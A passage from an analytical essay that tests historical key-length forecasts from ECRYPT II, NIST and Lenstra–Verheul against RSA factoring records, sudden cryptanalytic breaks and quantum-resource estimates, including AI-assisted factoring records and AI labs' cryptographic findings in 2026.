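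ECRYPT II left the figures for the two richest attackers unchanged, although three more years of Moore's law should have added two bits. It also noted that 5 percent inflation over 15 years would double all the budgets, adding another bit, but did not adjust the figures. As a result, a small organisation with $10,000 and a medium one with $300,000 ended up in the same row. A criminal using malware, with no budget, now came within one bit of a company with $10 million. A budget in dollars misses attackers who steal their computing power, and it would equally miss anyone who stole computing power to modify an open-weight model.

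ECRYPT II also compared its figures with Lenstra and Verheul's. For 2008, it took their recommendation as about 75 bits, against 83 from the updated 1996 table. Lenstra and Verheul's figure assumes an attacker with $50 million who wants the key in two days. With $300 million, that attacker could find an 83-bit key in about 85 days (ECRYPT II gives 64), while the updated table implies 73 days. The two methods therefore give nearly the same price for computing. The eight-bit difference comes from different assumptions about how much the attacker spends and how long the search may take.

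### From bits to years

Since the lengths in the table protect data for only a few months, ECRYPT II published a second list that turns bits into years.

| Security level | Approximate protection | ECRYPT II's description |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | at most 4 years | smallest general-purpose level in 2009 |
| 96 bits | 10 years | legacy standard level |
| 112 bits | 20 years | medium-term protection |
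| 128 bits | 30 years | long-term protection |
| 256 bits | foreseeable future | good protection against quantum computers |

The four years of protection listed for 80 bits do not apply equally to every attacker. ECRYPT II set a minimum of 84 bits against an intelligence agency for even a few months, so the list describes 80 bits as only "very short-term protection" against agencies. The four years make more sense for a large organisation, where the minimum was 78 bits. The two extra bits cover three years of Moore's law on top of the first few months.

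At the higher levels, the list is more cautious than Moore's law requires. A 112-bit key has 28 bits more than the agency's minimum, enough for 42 years at one bit every 18 months, but ECRYPT II rated it for only 20 years. A 128-bit key would last 66 years by the same arithmetic, but ECRYPT II rated it for 30. ECRYPT II acknowledged that these two levels were a bit conservative, but chose them partly because well-tested standard ciphers already came in those sizes, so users would gain little from an exact minimum of, say, 98 bits.

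The caution also reflects doubt about the forecast. ECRYPT II reported that its partners generally had rather little confidence in recommendations for more than about ten years ahead, especially for public-key systems. Attack methods have often improved in jumps. The number field sieve, for example, factors a 1024-bit number about 1,000 times faster than the method before it. ECRYPT II nevertheless advised users to assume that progress would follow the past trend, because they could at least defend that assumption. Being able to defend it doesn't make a 30-year forecast reliable.

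A successor project, ECRYPT-CSA, simplified the list in 2018. It treated 80 bits as a legacy level that new systems should not use. It recommended 128-bit symmetric keys and 3072-bit RSA keys for at least ten years of protection, whereas the earlier lists had rated the 128-bit level at about 30 years. For 30 to 50 years of protection, it recommended 256-bit symmetric keys and 15,360-bit RSA keys.

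### NIST's strength classes and dates

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the bureau that adopted DES, sets rules for how US federal agencies protect unclassified information. It sorts algorithms into strength classes, mainly 112, 128, 192 and 256 bits, and announces how long agencies may use each class, so users don't need to estimate an attacker's budget or a doubling time. In the schedule that ECRYPT II described in 2009, 80 bits was sufficient until 2010, and agencies were to use at least 112 bits after that. NIST later planned to end the 112-bit class too and require 128 bits from 1 January 2031.

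The dates can change. In 2009 ECRYPT II noted that NIST recommended the strongest form of triple DES, which applies the DES cipher three times, through 2030 because it offered 112 bits of security. NIST disallowed encryption with it from 2024, seven years early.

NIST's guidance distinguishes applying protection, such as encrypting a file or signing a contract, from processing data that is already protected, such as decrypting the file or checking the signature. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) uses four labels. An "acceptable" algorithm is approved. A "deprecated" one is still allowed, but the data's owner must weigh some risk. Agencies may no longer use a "disallowed" algorithm to apply protection, but they may keep it for "legacy use", which means processing old data, such as decrypting files with triple DES.

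Without legacy use, agencies would lose access to their own archives. Barker and Roginsky note that forbidding people to decrypt old files would not make them safer, because an attacker can break weak encryption whether or not the owner opens the files. They advise telling users that the contents may no longer be secret and replacing any passwords or keys in the files. Old signatures are easier to handle, since the recipient can refuse to trust them. ECRYPT II made a similar distinction and suggested that the owner of a signed document sign it again with a longer key before the old one becomes weak.

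In *Recommendation for Key Management*, Barker and Barker (2025) advise treating encrypted information as suspect if unauthorised people could have obtained it at any time before the algorithm became weak, even if the owner encrypts it again for storage. Data that never left the owner's control may still be secret. They conclude that anything outsiders can obtain in encrypted form needs a high level of protection from the start.

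### Covering the last day of use

NIST calls the period during which an algorithm should keep data secure its security lifetime. The algorithm must last through the whole period in which people use it to encrypt, plus the life of the last data they encrypt. Equivalently:

last date for encrypting = end of the algorithm's security lifetime − number of years the data must stay secret

Barker and Barker give the example of an algorithm whose security lifetime ends on 31 December 2050. If data must stay secret for ten years, nobody should encrypt it with that algorithm after 31 December 2040. People can go on decrypting it for the remaining ten years.

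Suppose a hospital starts using an encryption system in January 2027, plans to keep it for eight years and must keep each patient's record secret for 25 years. The last record, encrypted in December 2034, must stay secret until December 2059, so the hospital needs an algorithm that will last 33 years. The algorithm that expires at the end of 2050 would be unsuitable from the start, because the last date for encrypting a 25-year record with it was 31 December 2025. The 33 years are also slightly more than the 30 that ECRYPT II lists for 128-bit keys, so a cautious hospital would choose 256 bits.

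Both numbers in the sum are uncertain. A security lifetime can end early if someone finds a weakness or computers improve faster than expected. Barker and Barker also warn against underestimating how long a system will stay in service and how long its data will remain sensitive. Decisions about sensitivity that people first regarded as temporary have often proved inadequate.

### Drafts that move the dates

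NIST has been revising this guidance. Barker and Barker's text is a draft of Special Publication 800-57 Part 1, Revision 6, which NIST issued in December 2025 and opened for comment until February 2026. The draft removes the time frames and refers readers to Special Publication 800-131A for them.

The draft also questions whether one number can describe the security of very different systems. Improved attacks and the prospect of quantum computers affect some algorithms much more than others. NIST therefore sorts the newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers into five categories, each defined by comparison with a known task. For example, breaking a category 1 system should take at least as many resources as searching for a 128-bit AES key.

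NIST is revising Special Publication 800-131A, *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*. The last final version is from 2019 (Barker and Roginsky, 2019). NIST released a draft of Revision 3, also by Barker and Roginsky, in October 2024, and its web page for the revision still listed only that draft in April 2026.

The 2024 draft keeps 1 January 2031 as the date for moving to 128 bits for block ciphers (the family that includes DES and AES) and hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data. It relaxes the plan for RSA and elliptic-curve systems by letting agencies keep using 112-bit versions after 2030, though NIST would label them deprecated. NIST wants agencies to replace these systems altogether because large quantum computers would break them. Barker and Roginsky reasoned that it would be wasteful to make everyone move to longer RSA keys first and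 then to new algorithms a few years later. In November 2024 NIST also published a draft transition plan, Internal Report 8547, which would disallow RSA and elliptic-curve systems of every key length after 2035.

Barker and Roginsky wrote in 2024 that 112-bit public-key systems did not appear to be in imminent danger, though they suggested that prudent users consider moving to 128 bits on the original date. The cost of changing systems twice influenced the new schedule as much as any estimate of attackers' capabilities did. NIST's dates are therefore partly forecasts and partly decisions about what organisations can manage, so they don't measure only how fast attackers improve.

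### Keys far longer than necessary

For symmetric ciphers, users can largely avoid the forecasting problem by choosing a key much longer than any reasonable forecast requires. ECRYPT II's 2009 estimate for AES shows how large this margin is. The estimate is based on a $13 chip, including its share of circuit boards and power supplies, with two AES units that each test 92 million keys a second. A search for a 128-bit key covers 2¹²⁷ keys on average. To finish in a month, an attacker would need about 3.6 × 10²³ chips, costing $4.6 × 10²⁴.

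If the price halved every 18 months, the machine would still cost $4.2 × 10¹⁴ in 2055. That is several times the annual output of the world economy, and more than a million times the budget ECRYPT II assumes for an intelligence agency. At that rate, the price would take 50 years to fall from the first figure to the second, so the first seems to date from about 2005, although the report appeared in 2009.

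Most errors in such an estimate hardly matter. ECRYPT II thought custom chips might be 10 to 100 times cheaper than the chips it priced, but the attack would still cost trillions of dollars in 2055. The 2012 edition put the initial cost at $2.8 × 10²⁴ and the cost in 2058 at $6.6 × 10¹⁴. An attacker would need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ chips at the search speeds it gives, and at $13 each these would cost 13 times its initial figure. But a 13-fold error is equivalent to less than four bits of key length, or between five and six years of Moore's law.

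An error in the doubling time would be more serious, because it compounds. If prices halved every 12 months instead of every 18, the machine would cost about $4 billion in 2055, and custom chips could bring that down to between $40 million and $400 million, which an intelligence agency could afford. But prices would have to fall that fast for 50 years, and the DES record suggests a doubling time of 18 months or longer. After the 30 years for which ECRYPT II recommended 128 bits, the machine would still cost about $40 trillion, even at the faster rate and with the cheapest custom chips. A 256-bit key multiplies the work by 2¹²⁸, which is more than any plausible fall in computing prices could offset.

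A large margin also helps against attackers who are content to find any one of many keys. They can do part of the work in advance, store the results and compare them with messages that different people have encrypted. In ECRYPT II's example, an attacker prepares with 2⁸⁵ operations, stores 2⁴³ results and then needs 2⁸⁴ further steps to find one 128-bit key out of 2⁴³. ECRYPT II considered 80-bit keys practically breakable in this way and suggested doubling the key length as a simple remedy.

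This margin requires little extra computing. Blaze and colleagues observed that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, and that encryption is often a small part of what a system does. AES with a 256-bit key puts each block of data through 14 rounds of scrambling instead of the 10 used with a 128-bit key, so it takes about 40 percent more work. Blaze and colleagues saw little reason to match the strength of encryption to the value of each message, because it was simpler and cheaper to give every message the protection that the most sensitive one needed.

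Extra security is much more expensive for RSA, because each added bit of key contributes so little. ECRYPT II used the same formula L as Lenstra and Verheul and assumed that a 512-bit RSA key is as hard to break as a 50-bit symmetric key. This gives

security level of a k-bit RSA key = log₂ L(2^k) − 14

A 1024-bit RSA key then has a security level of 73 bits, and a 2048-bit key has 103. Adding those 30 bits of security takes 1,024 more bits of RSA key but only 30 more bits of symmetric key.

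| Security level | RSA length, ECRYPT II | RSA length, NIST |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1248 | 1024 |
| 112 | 2432 | 2048 |
| 128 | 3248 | 3072 |
| 256 | 15,424 | 15,360 |

NIST rates a 2048-bit RSA key at 112 bits of security, nine more than ECRYPT II does, so their estimates of the work needed to break it differ by a factor of about 500. RSA users cannot easily make that uncertainty irrelevant by choosing a huge key. Going from 128 to 256 bits of security requires a key five times as long. With ordinary methods, RSA decryption time grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so each decryption would take about 125 times as long. Barker and Barker add that unnecessarily large keys need more memory and bandwidth, and that some communications protocols cannot accommodate them.

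Users also cannot avoid this expense by lengthening only the symmetric key. Many systems encrypt a message with a symmetric cipher and send the symmetric key to the recipient under RSA. An attacker who breaks the RSA key can recover the symmetric key and read the message. By NIST's figures, a 256-bit AES key sent under 2048-bit RSA therefore gives only 112 bits of protection.

A developer of open-weight models is probably more like an RSA user than an AES user. If keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model also removes useful knowledge, a wide margin makes the model less useful, and the developer may be tempted to remove only as much as the forecast requires. An error in the forecast then matters much more than it does for someone who can switch from a 128-bit to a 256-bit AES key.

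## Were the projections right where attacks improved gradually?

RSA is a good test of these projections because attacks on it have mostly improved in small steps, and researchers have published dated results. Since 1991 they have shared a list of target numbers, issued as challenges by the company RSA. Each is the product of two secret primes, and anyone can check a claimed factor with a single division.

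The record computations have two main steps. In sieving, computers search for a vast number of arithmetic relations connected with the target number. The matrix step then combines these relations to find the number's prime factors. Thousands of separate machines can share the sieving, but the matrix step needs a lot of memory and machines that exchange data quickly.

### The estimate of 1978

In 1978 the inventors of RSA estimated that factoring a 100-digit number, about 330 bits, would take roughly a century of computing. Smart and Thomé note that numbers of this size were safe from factoring for barely a decade. By 1988 standard university computers could help with the sieving for a 100-digit number, and Lenstra and Manasse were collecting their results by email. A single data-centre chip can now factor a 100-digit challenge number in 51 seconds, according to the page for *cuda-mpqs*, a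 factoring program from Paderborn University.

The estimate of a century of computing was a poor guide to how long such a key would last because it made no allowance for better methods or machines, though it may have been fair for those of 1978. Lenstra and Verheul's model allowed for both to improve, but the public record so far suggests that it allowed for too much improvement.

### The table and the public record

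According to Lenstra and Verheul's formula, an 829-bit RSA key was long enough only until 1996 or 1997, and an 896-bit key until 1998 or 1999. Public teams factored an 829-bit number nearly 24 years later than the formula's date for that size, and an 896-bit number about 28 years later.

| Size in bits | Publicly factored | Adequate until | Gap in years | Break expected at the model's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
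| 512 | August 1999 | about 1986 | 14 | starting point |
| 768 | December 2009 | 1994 or 1995 | 15 | 2009 |
| 829 | February 2020 | 1996 or 1997 | 24 | 2011 |
| 862 | September 2026 | 1997 or 1998 | 29 | 2012 |
| 896 | September 2026 | 1998 or 1999 | 28 | 2013 |

Much of the gap is deliberate. The "adequate until" dates mark how long a key gives the protection that DES gave in 1982, not when a break first becomes likely. For 1999 the formula requires about 915 bits. Breaking such a key would have taken some 400,000 times as much work as a team needed to factor a 512-bit number that year.

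The last column applies the model to public teams, assuming that they keep spending what the 1999 team spent while the cost of an attack halves every nine months. At that rate, attackers need 14 years to gain a factor of 400,000. The margin can therefore explain the gaps for 512 and 768 bits, but not gaps of 24 to 29 years. After 2009, the public record advanced much more slowly than the model's rates imply.

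Those who set public records also spend little. Smart and Thomé trace this habit to Lenstra and Manasse, who asked how large a number they could factor in a month using only free computing time. More than 600 volunteers contributed to the factorisation of a 129-digit number in 1994. A government or criminal organisation willing to pay could have factored larger numbers than the public record at any time.

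### What the records cost

The 512-bit factorisation of 1999 took less than 10,000 Mips years, or about 22 years on the 450 MHz PC that Lenstra and Verheul used as their reference. The 768-bit factorisation of 2009 took the equivalent of 2,000 years on a single 2.2 GHz processor core, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. The 2009 record came in the year the model implies, but it took about 90 times as much machine time as the 1999 factorisation.

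By the formula for the number field sieve, the 768-bit number was about 6,000 times harder to factor than the 512-bit one, so each year of machine time achieved roughly 70 times as much in 2009 as in 1999. The model assumes a 10,000-fold improvement per dollar over ten years. Machine time also became cheaper, but its price would have had to fall by a factor of about 150 to make up the difference.

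The 829-bit number, called RSA-250 for its 250 decimal digits, took 2,700 core-years to factor, according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, quotes the team's breakdown of 2,450 core-years for sieving and 250 for the matrix. The number was about six times harder to factor than the 768-bit one but needed only a third more core time, so each core-year was four or five times as productive as in 2009. Processors and software had improved, but the algorithm was still the number field sieve.

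Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises the technical account that Lu published six days later. Lu started from CADO-NFS, an open-source program for the number field sieve, and moved the computationally heavy parts to GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Cognition's Devin agents, AI systems that write and test software, helped write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs.

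The job used about 4,900 GPU-days: 643 for choosing the starting polynomials, 3,813 for sieving and 467 for the matrix. The main computation took about two weeks. The job ran on spare capacity, but Lu estimated that it would have cost about $414,000 at market prices.

Lu estimates that sieving became about ten times cheaper than with the best previously known public methods. None of the saving came from a new algorithm. Better hardware and software both contributed, but their shares are hard to separate because the new code was written for the new chips. At the model's rates, the whole attack would have become about 400 times cheaper in the six and a half years since RSA-250.

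Sixteen days after Lu's result, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, lists the two primes and credits the company's AI model Claude. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software for GPUs and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The run used a little over twice Lu's GPU time to factor a number about 2.6 times harder to factor than Lu's. If Weis and Lu used similar chips, the run would cost around $900,000 at Lu's prices.

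The Paderborn program gives a better idea of what hardware alone can do, because it uses the quadratic sieve, the method that the number field sieve replaced. The team that used the quadratic sieve in 1994 thought a 512-bit number was almost within the method's reach, given massive computing power, but called such an attempt "the last gasp of an elderly workhorse". The Paderborn group has since factored the 512-bit number that was first broken in 1999, using about 700 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $2,500 at Lu's prices.

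### Why the public record fell behind

One explanation is that factoring methods improved more slowly than assumed. Silverman saw less room for better algorithms than Lenstra and Verheul did, and he seems to have been closer to the truth, since no one has published a replacement for the number field sieve since 1999.

Another explanation is that fewer people were trying. RSA had once offered prizes as high as $200,000, but it ended the contest. When the 862-bit number was factored, Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Hall in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that factoring it should take roughly three times as much work as RSA-250 and was "certainly feasible". Yet nobody had publicly done it in more than six years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors attacks on RSA, lists three challenge numbers factored in 2026, the third having 895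 bits. Three results in one year after such a long pause suggest that people could have factored larger numbers earlier than the public record shows.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but we can't tell from the dates of the records how much each contributed. AI coding agents may have helped mainly by reducing the skilled labour an attempt needs. If so, future records may follow the available computing power more closely than records did in the 2010s.

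### Are 1024-bit keys within reach?

Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that after the 896-bit record, Weis said 1024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets. The arithmetic supports this for organisations that already own the chips. By the formula, a 1024-bit number is about 30 times harder to factor than an 896-bit one, so scaling up Weis's run gives 900 GPU-years. Weis reportedly estimates about 2,000. An owner of 10,000 GPUs would therefore need 1 to 2.5 months, and anyone renting them at Lu's prices would pay $28 million to $62 million.

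A reader commenting on Schneier's post in 2020 estimated that factoring a 1024-bit key would cost "many millions of dollars". That estimate still holds for someone who has to rent the computers. A company with idle GPUs pays much less, and many more companies now have them.

Silverman objected to estimates of this kind because he thought attackers would run short of memory. That doesn't seem to have happened in the record factorizations so far. The matrix step took about 9 percent of the work for RSA-250 and about the same share for RSA-260, even after Lu moved it to GPUs. By Lenstra and Verheul's square-root rule, a 1024-bit number would need about nine times as much memory as RSA-260, which doesn't look prohibitive for a large cluster.

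The cost of attacking 1024-bit RSA keys may already have fallen further. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that agents working with cryptographers had found cheaper ways to factor these keys and to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2048 bits remain far out of reach of these methods, since by the same formula they are about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit number.

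Even so, 1024-bit keys have lasted far better than Lenstra projected in 2004. At the rate Lenstra assumed, the cost of breaking one would have fallen from 400 million dollar-days to less than one by 2026, so a one-dollar device could have done it within a day. Lenstra's starting figure may have been too low, because it came from designs for special-purpose hardware that had not been built. But most of the error must come from the assumed rate, which cut the projected cost by a factor of nearly 700 million in 22 years.

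### Failures that nobody announces

These comparisons use only published attacks. If secret attackers are years ahead, as Lenstra and Verheul assumed, a public break that comes after the projected date is weak evidence that the projection was too cautious.

Even when a result is published, others may not know how it was obtained. Lu first posted only a 130-digit prime and joked about using paper and pencil. Anyone could confirm within moments that it divided RSA-260, but for six days outsiders couldn't tell whether Lu had a new algorithm or a large computer. Hall's article, written during those six days, said that Lu had seemingly not used AI.

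Rumours are harder still to use as evidence. In late November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, citing several sources, said that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a drastically faster way to factor numbers on ordinary computers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identifies six Google papers as a likely source of the story. Charles Guillemet of the hardware company Ledger replied that the papers only proved the running time of the existing number field sieve and did not change recommended key lengths. A few days later the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi claimed to have seen an unreleased Anthropic paper with a major code-breaking result, according to Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026). People choosing key lengths that week could not judge how much weight to give these claims.

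Measuring how much effort researchers have put into finding attacks cannot correct for secrecy either. *Measuring Cryptanalytic Effort* (2026), an analysis that AI models carried out under the cryptographer Matthew Green, estimates research effort from about 2,900 publications. Its totals cover only public work, so they cannot be used to determine how much effort intelligence agencies have added.

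The gaps in the table are still useful as a measure of the lead a secret attacker would have needed. To factor an 896-bit number before its date in the model, an agency would have had to do in 1998 what the public did in 2026, a lead of about 28 years. For 768 bits, a lead of 15 years would have been enough. If agencies are ten years ahead, the dates held for every size in the table, but if they are 20 years ahead, the dates for 512 and 768 bits may have failed.

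Silverman's forecast is easier to score because it was about public records. The straight line that put 768 bits in 2019 and 1024 bits in about 2037 also gives 829 bits in 2023, 862 in late 2025 and 896 in 2028. It was ten years late for 768 bits, but within about three years for each of the three sizes broken since. Silverman was therefore the better forecaster of public records, but the line isn't a safe guide to key lengths, because keys must also withstand attackers who publish nothing.

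A forecast is easier to score later if the forecaster publishes the assumptions separately from the recommended date. Outsiders can then compare an assumed price of computing, or an assumed rate of improvement in methods, with public evidence long before the date arrives. Lenstra and Verheul did this, so outsiders can tell that their assumed rates were faster than the public record shows, even though nobody can say whether a secret attacker ever broke keys earlier than they projected.

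Developers who make an inability claim about an open-weight model will probably get even less feedback. Someone who factors a challenge number can publish the answer and be admired for it, but anyone who elicits a dangerous capability from a model has good reason to keep it secret. Several years without a reported success would therefore be weak evidence that the claim had held, unless people with known budgets had tried and published their failures.

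## What happened when attack methods improved suddenly?

Attacks on RSA became easier in small steps, so a forecaster could misjudge the pace and still be right about the direction. Several other systems lost much of their strength within a few months or years, after somebody found a new method. A doubling time fitted to the earlier attacks would not have predicted these sudden losses.

### Discrete logarithms in small-characteristic fields

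Many public-key systems depend on the discrete logarithm problem. The user takes a public element g of a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, and raises it to a secret power x. Computing gˣ is easy, but recovering x from gˣ is hard if the field is well chosen. Some designers used fields of small characteristic, such as those where 1 + 1 = 0 or 1 + 1 + 1 = 0, because computers handle them efficiently.

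In June 2012 a Japanese team reported solving the discrete logarithm problem in a 923-bit field of characteristic three, which took 148 days on 252 processor cores. The record for characteristic two was 613 bits, set in 2005. Then the French cryptographer Antoine Joux and a group in Dublin began breaking each other's records.

| Date | Size of field in bits (characteristic two) | Solved by |
|---|---|---|
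| September 2005 | 613 | Joux and Lercier |
| 11 February 2013 | 1,778 | Joux |
| 19 February 2013 | 1,971 | Dublin group |
| 22 March 2013 | 4,080 | Joux |
| 11 April 2013 | 6,120 | Dublin group |
| 21 May 2013 | 6,168 | Joux |
| 31 January 2014 | 9,234 | Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel |

A straight line through the results of 2005 and 2012 would have reached 6,168 bits in the 2120s. Joux's computation reached that size in May 2013, using less than 550 core-hours, or about three weeks on a single core. Factoring the 829-bit RSA number took roughly 43,000 times as much computing time.

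The elements of these fields can be written as polynomials. If a polynomial is a product of smaller ones, its logarithm is the sum of theirs, so an attacker wants to break polynomials into small factors. Older methods tried many combinations and kept the few that factored. The new methods used an identity that guarantees small factors. In a field with q elements, x^q − x is the product of (x − a) over every element a.

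In June 2013 Barbulescu, Gaudry, Joux and Thomé turned this into an algorithm they called quasi-polynomial. Each step rewrites the logarithm of a polynomial as a combination of logarithms of polynomials of at most half the degree. About log₂ D steps reduce a polynomial of degree D to many polynomials of degree one, whose logarithms are easy to find. Each step multiplies the number of polynomials by a moderate factor, so for an n-bit field of the most vulnerable kind the total work grows roughly as n^(c log n), for some constant c. The running time of the earlier methods has the same general form as the L formula for RSA and eventually grows much faster.

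The record fields had a convenient structure that made them easier to attack than most. But in 2014 Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel also examined two systems whose designers had rated them at 128 bits of security. They estimated that one had only about 59 bits, and they broke the other. If falling computing costs give attackers one bit every 18 months, it would take more than a century for them to gain the 69 bits that the first system lost.

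Few products used these fields, so the practical damage was small. The method doesn't work in fields of large prime characteristic, where the best attack is still a version of the number field sieve. Smart and Thomé give the 2019 record for a general field of that kind as 795 bits. In the same year a team solved a 30,750-bit problem in characteristic two.

### Pairing-friendly curves

Pairing-friendly curves lost less security. A pairing takes two points on an elliptic curve and produces an element of a much larger finite field, which is useful for some kinds of signature and encryption. An attacker can therefore target either the curve or the field. For one popular 254-bit curve, the field size is 12 × 254 = 3,048 bits. Designers rated the system at 128 bits of security because computing discrete logarithms in such a field seemed about as hard as factoring an RSA number of that length.

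In 2015 and 2016 Razvan Barbulescu, Taechan Kim and colleagues adapted the number field sieve to exploit the field's extension degree, 12. Because 12 is not prime, an attacker can treat the field as a stack of smaller extensions. Later estimates put the security of the 254-bit curve at about 100 to 110 bits, down from 128. If attackers gain one bit every 18 months, losing those 18 to 28 bits removes 27 to 42 years of protection.

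No public attack comes close to breaking 100-bit security. Designers could also restore the lost security by using larger curves. Many systems moved to a 381-bit curve, though by more cautious estimates, full 128-bit security required about 460 bits.

### MD5 and SHA-1

Hash functions have failed suddenly too. An attacker looks for a collision, two different files with the same short fingerprint, because a signature on one file is then also valid for the other. Trial and error finds a collision in an n-bit hash after about 2^(n/2) attempts. Against trial and error, the 128-bit MD5 therefore had a security level of 64 bits, and the 160-bit SHA-1 had 80.

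Smart and Thomé recount that Hans Dobbertin found a collision in a component of MD5 in 1996, five years after Ron Rivest had proposed the function, and that cryptographers began advising against it. MD5 stayed in wide use despite this advice. A team led by Xiaoyun Wang announced a collision for the full function in 2004, and ordinary computers can now find collisions in some settings within hours. In 2012 the Flame malware used weaknesses in MD5 to attack Microsoft's operating systems.

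Many users had moved to SHA-1, which has a similar design. In 2005 Wang's team described a theoretical attack on it that needed about 2⁶⁹ steps instead of 2⁸⁰. Under Lenstra's 2004 formula, 80-bit security is adequate until 2018 and 69-bit security only until 2001. The attack therefore moved SHA-1's projected expiry date 17 years earlier, to four years before the attack was announced.

After that, the price fell fairly predictably. In 2012 Jesse Walker of Intel projected that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $2.8 million that year, $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published the first collision in February 2017, using about $110,000 of computing, so Walker's projection was right to within a factor of three. Smart and Thomé date the first collision to 2015, at $2,000, but that attack worked only if the attacker could also choose the function's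 internal starting value. They report that in 2020 Leurent and Peyrin spent less than $100,000 on a more dangerous kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how each of the two files begins.

Walker's forecast worked because the new method was already public. A doubling time can describe how a known attack gets cheaper, but before 2004 forecasters had no such attack on SHA-1 to extrapolate from.

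### Shor's algorithm

In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could quickly factor large numbers and find discrete logarithms, which would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to do this at the key sizes people use.

To factor 15, for example, one can take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 15. These run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49, whose neighbours, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. The same method usually works for a large RSA number, but an ordinary computer has no fast way to find the period. A quantum computer can work on a combination of many powers at once and make the possible outcomes interfere, so that a measurement is likely to reveal the period. A similar procedure recovers private keys for elliptic-curve systems.

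With textbook arithmetic, the number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows with about the cube of the key length. RSA decryption grows at the same rate, so doubling the key multiplies the work by about eight for both the attacker and the owner. The owner's advantage over the attacker, which every key-length table relies on, therefore no longer grows as keys get longer. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues estimated that RSA would need keys of about a terabyte to survive such an attack.

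A projection for RSA depends on when someone can build a quantum computer large enough to break it. Researchers measure the computer's size in physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so the computer has to combine many of them to form each reliable qubit.

| Year of estimate | Physical qubits to break 2048-bit RSA | Running time | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
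| 2012 | 1 billion | about a day | about 1 billion |
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 7 million |
| 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | under 7 million |

Fowler and colleagues made the first estimate, which was for a number of about this size. Gidney and Ekerå made the second, and Craig Gidney of Google made the third. The 2025 estimate assumes the same hardware as the 2019 estimate, including one error per thousand operations, so better algorithms and error correction account for the whole reduction. Gidney saved qubits mostly by letting the machine run longer. The total effort hardly changed (last column), but the number of qubits required fell by a factor of 20, and that number determines when the first attack becomes possible.

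In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum lowered the estimate to below 100,000 qubits by using a more compact error-correcting code that needs connections between distant qubits. A month later Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic curve within minutes. They kept their circuits secret but published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders verify that the circuits exist without seeing them. For comparison, Google's Willow chip from late 2024 had 105 qubits.

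From 2012 to 2025, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA fell about a thousandfold, halving every 16 months on average. That rate resembles Moore's law, but it comes from only three papers, and the 2026 estimate cut the number another tenfold in nine months.

### The findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods used across the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there. The companies said that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. They are nevertheless moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

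The US government had already responded on 2 December, when the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum algorithms, in a press release reproduced in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The two messages are compatible if the attack is very expensive today and likely to get cheaper.

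Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar account. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and the agency kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

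The response most relevant to key lengths came from NIST (2026), which called it "both prudent and urgent" to re-evaluate its projections. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that these projections concern how long present-day encryption will remain adequate, and that NIST promised a faster retirement schedule. Soghoian adds that NIST's statement of confidence in the new post-quantum standards seems to concern different research, a theoretical attack on those standards that Anthropic published on 30 November. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged that attack impractical.

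None of these statements names the affected algorithms or gives the cost of an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Whitehouse would not say whether the attack needs a quantum computer. Outsiders also don't know whether the NSA had found the weaknesses earlier, which matters to anyone estimating how far ahead secret attackers are.

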